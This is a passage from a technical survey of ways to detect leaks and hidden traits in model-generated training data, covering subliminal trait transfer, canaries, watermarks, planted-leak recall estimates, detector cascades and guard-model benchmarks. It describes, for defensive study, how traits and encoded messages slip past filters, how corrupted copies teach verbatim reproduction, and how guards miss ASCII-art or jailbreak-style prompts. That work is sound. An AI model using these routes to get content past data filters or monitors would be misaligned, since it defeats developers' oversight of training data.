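The KL term measures how far the student's next-token probabilities on the training rows have moved from the base model's. The weight λ is 1 during the first pass through the data, then falls steadily to 0 by the end of the third. The table shows results, in percentage points, for students trained on 1,024 maths solutions written by animal-loving teachers. The rises in probability are averaged over all of training, and the accuracy gains are on the GSM-8K maths benchmark.

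| Student | Rise in the animal's probability, ordinary training | Rise, liminal training | Accuracy gain, ordinary training | Accuracy gain, liminal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.07 | 0.03 | 28.7 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.03 | −0.11 | 14.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | −0.14 | 12.5 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.32 | 34.8 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.32 | 4.14 | 23.9 | 25.4 |

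On average, the method lowered accuracy by less than one point, but it lowered Llama's by 7.3 points. Gemma was the only student with a large preference to suppress, and almost a third of that preference remained. Averaging over all of training also makes a method look better if it only delays the preference. With number sequences, the average rise fell from 3.0 points to 0.2.

Two other remedies did worse. Freezing some of the student's layers only partly reduced the preference, and freezing more of them made the student worse at maths. Stopping training early did not prevent the trait, because students had acquired it by the time their progress on the task levelled off near the end of the first pass through the data.

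These results can be reconciled with the finding by Feng and colleagues that regularisation strengthens subliminal learning. Feng's methods limited changes in the weights, whereas the KL penalty limits changes in the student's output, so it directly opposes the small shifts in probability that carry the trait. Yanagisawa and colleagues did not establish why their method works, and they used at most 7,500 rows, so it might not work on far larger datasets.

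In a further experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths solutions written in French and questioned it in English.

| Training | Answers in French | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Liminal | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Penalty in the first pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Penalty in the last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

An early penalty clearly worked better than a late one. Applying it only in the first pass kept about nine tenths of the gain in accuracy, while the full method kept about three quarters. However, French isn't really a hidden trait, since anyone who reads the rows can see it. The researchers also tried to test the method on misalignment, but they could not reliably get misalignment to pass to their student models.

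## Planting canaries to measure what gets through

Since nobody knows how many leaks a real dataset contains, a tester can measure a filter's recall by planting some leaks and counting how many get through.

A marker planted for this purpose is called a canary. Canaries can label text that nobody should train on, so that a developer can find the text by searching for the label. They can also measure leakage, because the tester knows exactly what went in and can check whether it later turns up in a dataset or in a student model's answers.

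### The BIG-bench string

The best-known canary of the first kind comes from BIG-bench, a large 2022 collection of tests for language models. The blog post *reasons to care about canary strings* explains that the benchmark's tasks and any discussion of them were supposed to include a unique string of hexadecimal digits. A developer searches for this string and drops every document that contains it, because deleting only the string would leave the test questions in place. Other benchmarks later adopted longer markers that contain the BIG-bench string, so that one search would find them all.

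The same post lists five models that have reproduced the string: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, more recently, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A model can't guess a long random string, so this is good evidence that some documents containing it were in the training data. But the string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation, and a model could have learned it there without seeing any test questions. Another post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, infers that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data, but this doesn't follow from Gemini reproducing the string.

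Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter on canaries. It looks for the benchmark questions themselves. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini considers this the stronger method, though he would use both. The post's author considers it weaker, because some benchmark-related documents are hard to find efficiently without the canary. It is less clear how the string got into Claude Opus 4.5, since Anthropic's public statements often imply that it filters on canaries.

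Both methods have trouble with generated data, but the canary fails completely. It is usually at the top of a file, separate from the questions, so a teacher that rewords a question or reproduces it from memory would not normally include the string. As with identifiers, developers should search for the canary before giving the source documents to the teacher. If they keep a marked document for another purpose, they can label every row the teacher derives from it with its source.

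### Testing synthetic text for traces of a record

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) used canaries in the second way. Suppose a hospital trains a model on private records and publishes only synthetic records written by that model. A membership inference test measures whether an outsider could tell from the synthetic records if a particular private record was in the training data. Testers usually run this kind of test on the model, but here they have only the text.

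The researchers trained Mistral-7B on about 43,000 excerpts from film reviews and, separately, on 120,000 news articles. They prepared 1,000 canaries for each experiment and added about half of them to the training data, with several copies of each. The trained model then wrote a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The tester had to use this dataset to work out whether the model had trained on each canary.

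The most successful test used a 2-gram model, which predicts each word from the one before it:

P(second word | first word) = (C(first word, second word) + 1) / (C(first word) + V)

C is the number of times a word or pair appears in the synthetic data, and V is the size of the vocabulary. Adding 1 keeps the probability above zero for pairs that never appear. For example, if the vocabulary has 10,000 words, "clockwork" appears 50 times, and "mercy" follows it four times, the probability is 5/10,050, or about 0.0005. If "mercy" never follows it, the probability is 1/10,050.

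The canary's score is the product of the probabilities of all its word pairs. Some canaries score highly just because they consist of common phrases, so the researchers divided the score by the canary's average score in synthetic data from four reference models, two of which had trained on the canary.

The table gives each test's AUROC for distinguishing canaries in the training data from those left out. Random guessing would score 0.5. Two of the tests used the 25 synthetic rows most similar to the canary, measured by shared words or by embeddings.

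| Planted canary | Test on the model itself | 2-gram score | Shared words | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real film reviews | 0.911 | 0.741 | 0.602 | 0.586 |
| Unusual texts among film reviews | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.547 | 0.530 |
| Real news articles | 0.993 | 0.676 | 0.590 | 0.565 |
| Unusual texts among news articles | 0.996 | 0.654 | 0.552 | 0.506 |

The embedding search did little better than guessing because the synthetic data rarely contained anything close to a copy. In one experiment with film reviews, an average of 29.6 of a canary's word pairs appeared in the synthetic data if the model had trained on the canary, and 28.0 if it had not. For runs of eight words, the average was 0.1 in both cases. An n-gram filter would find nothing, because the evidence is in slight changes to how often ordinary words follow each other.

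These traces are much fainter than those in the model. With 16 copies of each canary among the film reviews, the test on synthetic text worked about as well as the test on the model with two copies, or with one copy if the tester allowed few false positives. The results for news were similar. A record would therefore have to appear roughly 8 to 16 times as often to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model.

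### Why strange strings leave little trace

Testers who examine a model directly prefer canaries with high perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token. Models memorise such strings well because they can't predict them from anything else. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that the test on the model improved steadily as perplexity rose. The test on synthetic text improved at first but then got worse, and was close to guessing for nearly random strings.

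The model has no reason to write the string, even if it has memorised it perfectly. When a developer asks for a film review, the model writes words that suit one, and nothing in the review makes a row of random characters likely to come next. The BIG-bench string is a canary of this type, so its absence from a generated dataset is almost no evidence that the teacher never saw the benchmark.

Meeus and colleagues therefore designed a canary that starts with the opening of a real record and continues with unusual text. The opening makes the model more likely to start generating similar text, and the unusual part is easier to memorise. They kept the perplexity of the whole canary at about 31 and varied the length of the opening. For film reviews, the AUROC was 0.673 with no natural opening, 0.760 with a 30-word opening, and 0.741 for entirely natural reviews. For news, the best result was 0.716,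 with a 20-word opening.

These gains are modest and disappear when false positives have to be rare. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the test found 10.1 percent of the entirely natural film reviews but only 6.9 percent of those with a 30-word natural opening. The tester also had the advantage of knowing the rest of the private dataset and being able to train reference models on it. That is reasonable for an audit, because the aim is to see how bad the leakage could be. A stranger trying to identify a record that appeared once would probably do much worse.

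### Removing the most predictable rows

A model assigns an unusually low negative log-likelihood (NLL) to rows it has memorised. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (Ma and Rajtmajer, 2026) uses this to clean synthetic data. Ma and Rajtmajer had models rewrite private texts, including Reddit posts about financial hardship, then trained a small model on some of the output and deleted the rows with the lowest NLL under that model. For posts rewritten by Phi-4, this filter and a similarity check reduced 2,000 rows to 702.

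Ma and Rajtmajer then trained another model on the rows and ran three membership tests on it. Before filtering, the AUROCs were 100, 0 and 0 percent. A score of 0 is as bad for privacy as 100, because an attacker can reverse every answer. After filtering, the AUROCs were 47.5, 52.4 and 49.2 percent, all close to guessing.

The improvement may be less complete than it looks, because all three tests rely on the probability the model assigns to a text, and the filter removes rows by nearly the same measure. A test based on something else might still succeed. Scores of exactly 100 and 0 are also suspiciously extreme, and may mean the tests were separating two styles of writing, which is much easier than recognising membership.

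A good score on these tests also doesn't mean nothing private is left. In one published example, the private post is about twin sisters, one with an autistic daughter, who became homeless after falling a month behind on rent. The synthetic version changes who the twins are but keeps the sisters, the autistic daughter, the homelessness and the missed month of rent. Ma and Rajtmajer acknowledge that someone could reconstruct a person's profile by combining such details from many rows, which their tests don't measure.

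### Invented facts

A marker that has to survive rewording must be part of the text's meaning. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) invented a dish called Heritage Pie, supposedly from Argentina and made with pheasant, okra and papaya, and had a language model write many different documents about it. A developer can later ask a student model where Heritage Pie comes from. If it reliably answers "Argentina", it almost certainly learned that from these documents, because the dish doesn't exist.

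The documents passed two standard filters for duplicates. The longest phrase they had in common was "The Heritage Pie is a", and no two were similar enough to count as near copies. They also passed a third filter, which looked for markers by flagging phrases with unusual frequency or negative log-likelihood. The third filter caught random strings and repeated passages of identical text.

To test whether the marker would survive further training, the researchers trained OLMo-7B on 1,000 of the documents mixed into 100 million tokens of ordinary text. They then trained the model to answer trivia questions. Afterward, it still gave the right details about Heritage Pie 76.5 percent of the time, far above chance.

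That is a large amount, around half a percent of the text. In small models trained from scratch on 100 million tokens, the marker became statistically significant at every document length only with 256 documents or more. It grew weaker as the researchers added more ordinary text, and slightly weaker when the documents varied more in wording, even though that variation helps them pass a filter for duplicates. The documents also teach the student something false, and a developer who knows the name can remove them all with a keyword search.

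In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) tested what rewriting does to an invented fact. They created 100 fictional patients, gave each a made-up drug such as "Mabsartinib", and added their records to 5,000 other synthetic medical records. A model kept the drug when asked to paraphrase a record and preserve every medical fact, but substituted a real drug, imatinib, when asked to replace any detail rare enough to identify the patient. A program that removes personal information took out names and addresses but left the drugs, because drugs don't count as identifiers.

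They also trained student models on each version of the records and measured the probability those models assigned to the drug's name. Removing identifiers gave little protection. Replacing rare details worked well when GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, even for patients whose records appeared 64 times. An invented fact is therefore a good marker for testing ordinary paraphrasing, but its disappearance after rare details are replaced doesn't show that common details are gone too.

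### Watermarks that leave a trace in a student

A statistical watermark is a pattern in a text's choice of words. A secret key and the last few tokens determine which of the possible next tokens the model favours. Anyone with the key can check whether a text contains more favoured tokens than chance would produce, but the text looks normal to everyone else. Some providers already use such watermarks. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched in the European Union since 2 August 2026 mark their text.

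A screener could use a watermark to find out which model wrote a dataset, but this is difficult for single rows. According to Android Authority, Anthropic warns that detection works poorly on short texts and that factual passages carry a weaker mark. Many training rows are both short and factual. Anthropic also warns that the key can't identify text written by other companies' models.

A student model trained on watermarked text can inherit a slight preference for the tokens the watermark favours. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that three watermarks were all detectable in the students, and that they made no significant difference to what the students learned. The detection test used the students' token probabilities, which an outsider often can't see.

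Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a test that needs only the student's answers. It works as follows:

1. The tester collects answers from the student, and text that the teacher writes under the real key and under many decoy keys.
2. For each collection, the tester calculates the average gradient in a small fixed model, which shows how its weights would have to change to make that text more probable.
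3. The tester removes the 100 directions in which the gradients of unmarked models vary most, because these mainly reflect the task.
4. The tester measures the cosine between what is left of the student's gradient and what is left of each key's.

The real key's rank among the decoys gives the false positive rate, just as a suspect student's rank among controls does. If the student never learned from text containing the real key, that key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking above all 999 decoys.

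The researchers tried this test on 1,200 student models trained on a teacher model's maths solutions. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, it detected 79 percent of them when the watermark depended on one-token windows, while an earlier test that counts favoured tokens detected 29 percent. With three-token windows, the new test detected 45 percent and the earlier one 1.3 percent.

The earlier test loses most of its power when the teacher writes at a low temperature, because the teacher then chooses the most probable token nearly every time, leaving little room for a mark. Further training on clean data can also hide the trace in the student's answers, though the trace remains in the weights. These students learned from the teacher's unaltered text. *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025) argues that heavy pretraining and a model's own ability to rephrase can weaken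 or erase a watermark. The newer results suggest this is too pessimistic for direct training on marked text, but a second model that rewrites the rows also replaces the word choices that carry the mark.

*Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to mark existing text. A model writes several paraphrases of each text, and a second model scores how probable each one is. The owner publishes the paraphrase whose score is closest to the original's, and later compares a suspect model's token probabilities with those of the scoring model. The method could detect marked text that made up less than 0.001 percent of the training data. It needs far less text than Heritage Pie did, but it needs the suspect model's token probabilities, whereas anyone can test for Heritage Pie by asking the model about it.

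A mark can reach a student even if it is never trained on the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only scored the student's answers, but the student still picked up a mark that was detectable in the form of its answers and in how it solved problems. To measure what a judge has passed on, a tester should plant the marker in the scores as well as in the rows.

If a student model reproduces an invented fact, such as Heritage Pie, it has learned from a particular set of documents. A watermark shows that the student learned from a particular model, but not whether it also learned any protected content.

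### Texts that survive their own removal

A tester can also give a student the first half of a protected text and see whether it writes the second half. Whether success proves that the student trained on the text depends on what counts as the same text, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) show in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*.

They trained models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, and collected passages of 50 tokens that a model could complete word for word from the first 25. They found 151,598 such passages for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. They then deleted the passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to about 40 percent of the passages when they deleted only exact copies, and about 1 percent when they deleted every stretch of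 text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage.

The researchers searched for text similar to a random sample of these passages and found that the filter had missed near-duplicates of all of them. After the strictest filtering, most of the remaining passages followed a simple pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. The 40 percent therefore mainly reflects how much an exact-match filter leaves behind, while the last 1 percent includes many passages that a model can complete by following the pattern.

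An adversary can exploit the same weakness. The researchers took recent texts that the models could not have seen, made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, and trained existing models on the copies. In some copies, random tokens replaced half of the original tokens, so almost no long runs of the original text survived. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to reproduce the original. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also worked, but a filter that normalises the text first would undo the change.

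### Measuring a filter with planted leaks

A developer can measure a filter's recall directly, without training a student:

1. List the kinds of leak the filter is supposed to catch, such as exact copies, paraphrases, translations, facts from after a cutoff date and encoded messages.
2. For each kind, make leaks from protected items that nobody used to build or tune the filter. The same teacher should write them, with the same prompts and format as the real rows.
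3. Give each planted row a hidden identifier, stored outside the text, and mix the rows into the dataset.
4. Run the complete screening process and record which stage removed each planted row. If a leak has to pass a search and then a judge to count as caught, the recalls of the two stages multiply.
5. Calculate recall for each kind of leak separately, with an interval.
6. Use the identifiers to delete every planted row that is left before anyone trains on the data.

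Suppose that the filter catches 57 of 60 planted paraphrases. Its measured recall is 57/60, or 95 percent, but another 60 paraphrases might have given a somewhat different result. The simplest formula for a 95 percent interval gives 89.5 to 100.5 percent, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured recall, n is the number of planted leaks, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 0.95 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 86 to 98 percent, so the filter may miss about 2 to 14 percent of such paraphrases.

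A filter that catches all 60 planted leaks may still miss others. If it misses 5 percent of leaks on average, the chance that it catches all 60 is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent. More generally, if a filter catches all n planted leaks, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/n.

| Planted leaks, all caught | Miss rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
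| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A perfect score is also weak evidence that one filter is better than another. If one filter catches all 60 leaks and a second misses three of them, they differ on only three rows. When two equally good filters differ on three rows, all three differences will favor the same filter a quarter of the time.

The interval assumes that the planted leaks are independent. Sixty paraphrases of six questions are not, because a filter that misses one version of a question will often miss the others. Planting one paraphrase of each of 60 questions is better. Some items are also harder to detect than others. Zhao and colleagues planted their patients in five groups of 20, with between 1 and 64 copies per patient. One group's drug names were harder to predict even for a model not trained on the records, so they compared each group's results with that model's before drawing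 conclusions about the number of copies.

When a trait exists only in the dataset as a whole, each planted leak has to be an entire dataset, so large samples are hard to produce. Cho and colleagues' test caught 15 of 24 biased datasets. The Wilson interval for its detection rate runs from about 43 to 79 percent and applies only to the kind of bias they planted.

Planting leaks doesn't measure false positives. For that, the developer needs a sample of rows that people have checked and found clean.

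### Why planted leaks may be easier to catch

The main problem with this procedure is that testers can only plant leaks they have thought of. If the same people built the filter, they probably designed it to catch those leaks. A recall of 95 percent on planted paraphrases doesn't measure how well the filter catches a code or a historical slip that nobody on the team imagined.

Planted leaks also tend to be tidier than real ones. A tester usually rewords a whole question and puts it in its own row, while a real leak may be half a question in the middle of a long conversation. Testers often repeat their canaries many times to get a measurable effect, as Meeus and colleagues did, but most private records appear only once or twice. A made-up drug name also stands out more than an unusual combination of an ordinary drug and a patient's age and town.

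The bias can also go in the opposite direction, as it did for n-gram filters when Yang and colleagues kept only rewordings that had got past a contamination check.

Developers can reduce the problem by asking people who haven't seen the filter to write some of the leaks, and by hiding some in long rows. They should also find real leaks by other means, such as reading a random sample of rows by hand, and check how many of those the filter catches. If it catches 95 percent of the planted leaks but only half of the real ones, the second figure is the better guide, even if it comes from a much smaller sample.

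## Combining the detectors and counting their errors

No detector covers all four kinds of leak. After measuring each detector separately, a developer still has to decide which ones to run, in what order, and what to do with the rows they flag.

| Detector | Reworded content | Implied facts | Encoded messages | Statistical traits | Access needed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
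| Keyword list (lexical) | If key terms survive | Listed names and dates | Known formats | No | Text, list | Very low | Synonyms |
| Exact or n-gram match (lexical) | Near copies | No | No | No | Text, protected items | Very low | One changed word per window |
| Word frequencies (statistical) | No | Shifts across the dataset | Crude codes | Rarely | Text, control dataset | Low | Can't say which rows to delete |
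| NLL or compression (statistical) | No | No | Crude codes | No | Text, scoring model | Low | Flags names and program code |
| Trait-prompt test (statistical) | No | No | No | Suspected traits | Model from the teacher's family | Moderate | Nobody guesses the trait |
| Embedding search with a judge, such as the LLM decontaminator (model-based) | Yes | No | No | No | Text, protected items | Moderate | Search never retrieves the leak |
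| Judge that checks claims (model-based) | Partly | Yes | No | No | Text, dated sources | High | Judge lacks context |
| Prompt recovery, such as SALVE (model-based) | No | No | No | Traits from a prompt | Teacher model | High | Finds only the strongest effects |
| Shared direction in updates, such as STIFLE (model-based) | No | No | No | Consistent traits | Several datasets, student's base model | High | Picks up harmless habits |
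| Trial student (model-based) | Partly | Facts spread over rows | No | Yes | Student's base model, control data | Highest | Nobody asks the right question |

In the column for encoded messages, the detectors catch only known formats and crude codes, because a well-made code leaves nothing in the text to find. For that kind of leak, the developer has to control the teacher's software or regenerate the responses.

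Access often limits which detectors a buyer can use before cost becomes a factor. A buyer who has only the text can search it, have a model judge it, and train a trial student on it, but can't run the trait-prompt test or recover a prompt unless the teacher, or a close relative of it, is an open model.

### A blocklist followed by a classifier

The usual way to combine detectors is a cascade, in which a test that needs little compute runs on every document and a test that needs more runs only on the documents the first one flags. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe one in unusual detail in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to train language models that knew little about biological weapons, so they removed related text from a training set of 550 billion tokens, mostly web pages.

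Their first stage was a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. A language model extracted candidate terms from 15,231 papers that experts had selected, and the researchers dropped any term too common in general biology papers. A document with fewer than two listed terms went straight into the training data. In pretraining, the main phase of training, 91.58 percent of documents did.

The other documents went to a small text classifier, ModernBERT-Large, which the team had trained on 198,184 labelled examples. The classifier processed long documents in chunks and rejected the whole document if any chunk scored above a threshold.

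Building and running this pipeline took about 0.83 percent as much compute as training the model. Roughly half of that went into generating varied examples to train the classifier. Running the classifier took about 0.25 percent of the model's training compute. Running it on every document would have taken about 3 percent, assuming the same compute per document.

The table shows how the trained models did on questions about the removed subject and on four general tests. In the second column the models chose among four printed options, and in the third they rated each answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score 25 percent on both.

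| Filter | Removed subject, options shown | Removed subject, options hidden | Average of general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist alone | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |

The classifier let harmless documents back in with almost no loss of protection. Most of the gain in the general average came from one of the four tests, so the higher average is weaker evidence than it looks. The scores of about 35 percent probably reflect some guessing from the options as well as remaining knowledge, since the same models scored close to chance when they couldn't compare the options.

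The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens about the removed subject, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. They could still use the information when the prompt included it.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small part of its data, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. A hidden preference in generated data is a tendency, so their success in filtering biology knowledge is little reason to expect the same pipeline to remove such a preference.

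### Leaks that never reach the second stage

In a cascade, the second detector sees only what the first one flags. Let r₁ be the share of leaks that the first stage flags, and r₂ the share of those that the second stage also flags. Then

recall of the cascade = r₁ × r₂ ≤ r₁

If an n-gram filter catches 20 percent of paraphrased leaks and a judge confirms 95 percent of the leaks it receives from the filter, the cascade catches 19 percent. A perfect judge would raise that to 20 percent.

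The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* had a measured recall of 98 percent, even though many of the test documents were papers that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. Technical terms are hard to replace, so they tend to remain after rewriting. A keyword list would do far worse on a rewritten maths problem about ducks, because most of its words can easily be changed.

Even the 98 percent may not hold for ordinary web pages. Most of the test documents came from the same collection of papers as the blocklist. The larger of the two test sets also included web documents, but the team drew these from documents the blocklist had already flagged, so the blocklist couldn't miss any of them.

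A first stage can reach high recall by passing more text to the next stage. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a cascade for selecting factual web pages. The cascade kept about 95 percent of the relevant pages with less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the best classifier on every page, which would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. A weak first stage may have to keep much more text to reach high recall. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a simple word-based classifier had to keep nearly half the crawl to find 98.5 percent of a set of maths pages, while labelling pages by subject found 98.0 percent and kept only 0.5 percent of the crawl.

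The AliceAI team also found that a small classifier and a larger one had similar overall scores but ranked documents differently. The documents that the small one wrongly rejected were especially valuable for training. Someone choosing a first-stage detector should therefore check which leaks it misses as well as how many.

Running detectors side by side avoids the limit. If the developer removes any row that either detector flags, recall is at least as high as the better detector's. False positives also combine, but their rate can't exceed the sum of the two separate rates.

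A developer with a small dataset, such as a million rows, can have the judge read everything, because a cascade may save too little to be worth the lost recall. At the 2026 prices below, a model can judge a million short answers for $3 to $950. At the top price, judging the roughly 410 million pretraining documents in *Deep Ignorance* would have cost about $390,000, even if they were no longer than those answers. A cascade makes sense at that scale, since the team's whole compute contract for pretraining was $476,000.

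### Few leaks among many rows

Suppose a dataset of a million rows contains 100 leaks, and a detector has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate. It flags 90 leaks and 9,999 clean rows, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The table adds a second detector that reads only the flagged rows and also has 90 percent recall.

| Stage | Leaks flagged | Clean rows flagged | Share of flags that are leaks |
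|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second detector, 1% false positives | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Second detector, 10% false positives | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |

The last row is probably more realistic. Clean rows that the first detector wrongly flags tend to resemble leaks, so the second detector is more likely to flag them than to flag other clean rows. A developer should measure the second detector's false positive rate on rows that the first one flagged, not on random rows.

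Accuracy, the share of all rows that a detector classifies correctly, is almost useless here because a detector that flags nothing would be 99.99 percent accurate on this dataset. *CascadeFilter* (2026) chooses the thresholds of a three-stage cascade to save money. It states that its method doesn't guarantee recall or performance on the rarer class, which is the class that matters in a screen for leaks.

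The value of a second stage depends on what the developer does with a flagged row. With 1 percent false positives, the second stage saves about 9,900 clean rows but lets nine more leaks through. If the teacher can easily write more rows, deleting everything the first detector flags is better. If someone has to investigate each flag, or if a flag amounts to an accusation against a supplier, 10,000 flags are too many.

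Deleting clean rows can do harm, because false positives cluster around certain subjects. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a keyword filter built to catch nearly all negative portrayals of AI, and it flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data. Models trained on the filtered data did about as well on general benchmarks, but the paper calls the filter probably unsuitable for production. In one version of their filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the deleted documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

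A developer can also remove only part of a document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens about medicine slowed learning of the subject 7,000-fold, in terms of compute, for models with 1.8 billion parameters. Removing part of a short row is less useful, because the rest may make no sense.

A detector's actual false positive rate may also differ from the one the developer aimed for. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset-level test for model-written text. The test measures vocabulary, rare word sequences, and how much three small models disagree about the text, then compares the results with those from a clean reference sample. With a simple threshold, it flagged clean text four times as often as intended. The rate came close to the target after the team stabilised the test's estimates and set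 the threshold on clean text not used to fit the test. The experiments were small and assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. Developers who generated the data already know that a model wrote it, but any dataset-level test needs the same kind of calibration, using clean samples as large as the batches it will screen.

### How well models judge text

Guard models are language models trained to recognise unsafe text, and developers might use them as ready-made detectors. In *Beyond Refusal*, Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on content whose sensitivity depends on its meaning, such as a guess at someone's religion, a damaging claim about a person, or an answer that accepts a dangerous falsehood. The test used answers from 13 language models to questions designed to elicit such content. Llama Guard 4 averaged an F1 of 0.01, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B averaged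 0.17.

A guard that flagged every answer would have scored far better than these guards did, with an F1 of about 0.86, because on average 78 percent of the answers contained sensitive content. The low scores imply that the guards missed nearly all of it, with recall of around 0.5 percent and 10 percent. GPT-5 labeled which answers were sensitive, and human reviewers fully agreed with its labels on only 77 percent of a sample of unprotected answers. That disagreement is far too small to explain an F1 of 0.01.

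Guards do much better on openly harmful text. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 supervision systems from 17 developers, including guards and general models told to act as judges. It left out borderline cases. The table shows the systems with the best detection rates on model-written answers. Prices are for processing one answer at a time, with the batch price in brackets where the benchmark gives one.

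| System | Type | Harmful answers detected | Clean answers flagged | Cost per million answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | General model | 96.1% | 6.9% | $14 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Guard | 95.8% | 0.0% | $86 ($11) |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 95.4% | 0.0% | $950 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model | 94.6% | 0.2% | $107 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Guard | 94.3% | 0.3% | $243 ($3) |

The differences in detection are too small to matter, but Ministral would flag 69,000 of a million clean answers. The benchmark had only 300 clean answers, so a detector with a measured false-positive rate of 0.0 percent could plausibly have a true rate of up to about 1 percent, or 10,000 false flags in a million.

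The systems also tended to react to the form of a text. In tests with prompts meant to trick a model into misbehaving, Lakera Guard detected 95.3 percent of the harmful ones but also flagged 81.9 percent of harmless requests written in the same style. Most systems failed when the words were drawn with symbols (ASCII art), and the median detection rate was 11.6 percent. A judge that works well on plain English may still miss the same content in an unusual format.

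A judge can also have an unfair advantage in a test if a related model wrote the test prompts. In the first run of *BELLS-O*, a small Mistral model detected about 97 percent of the harmful prompts, well ahead of the other systems. Waibl and colleagues suspected an unfair advantage because another Mistral model had written some of these prompts. After they had a different model reword those prompts, the detection rate fell to 94 percent, while the other systems' rates changed little. A developer should therefore test a judge on text written by the same teacher model whose rows it will screen.

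Test data can also make a lexical detector look better than it is. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) reports that a word-based classifier was nearly perfect at recognising sensitive documents until the researchers removed telltale markings from the text. Planted leaks can have telltale markings too, such as a name or a layout that no other row has.

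The most instructive failure involved a judge that had scored highest in its test. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. String matching took the least compute. A simple word-based classifier took more, but still orders of magnitude less than a small language model. On documents that a model had written for the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions had an F1 of 0.96, and a small model trained on labelled examples had 0.94.

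Sonnet was too expensive to read the whole corpus, so the team tried it as a second stage after the small model. On real data, the two stages together did worse than no filter. Models trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on questions about weapons than models trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differed from the generated ones, and that labelled examples may convey a subtle definition of harm better than instructions do. Filtering with the small model alone lowered accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where chance is 25 percent, without significantly lowering scores on other tests.

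A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it is given to read. Suleymanov and colleagues found that earlier judges, which had vague instructions, flagged answers that only repeated the question. They gave their own judge the question along with the answer, defined each category more strictly, and told it to ignore repetition and statements of uncertainty. A judge of training rows likewise needs the prompt as well as the response, because a response such as "Answer: B" reveals nothing by itself. To check a suspected paraphrase, it also needs the protected item. To check an implied fact, it needs the supposed author and date, and sources from before and after that date. If the facts may be spread across several rows, it needs those rows together.

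### Trying until something passes

A filter's recall describes one attempt, but a generation pipeline often makes many. If the filter rejects a row, the software asks the teacher for another version and submits that. Suppose that every version leaks and the filter lets only 2 percent of them through. The chance that at least one of 100 versions passes is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87, or 87 percent.

If a prompt produces a leak on every attempt, the chance that at least one gets past a filter with 98 percent recall exceeds 50 percent after 35 attempts. If the software retries without limit, every such prompt will eventually add a leak to the dataset, even though every row has passed the filter.

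The calculation assumes that all prompts are equally likely to produce a version that passes. If half of them have a pass rate of 4 percent and the other half never pass, the average is still 2 percent, but only 49 percent of the prompts get a leak through in 100 attempts. The 87 percent figure is therefore the worst case for an average pass rate of 2 percent.

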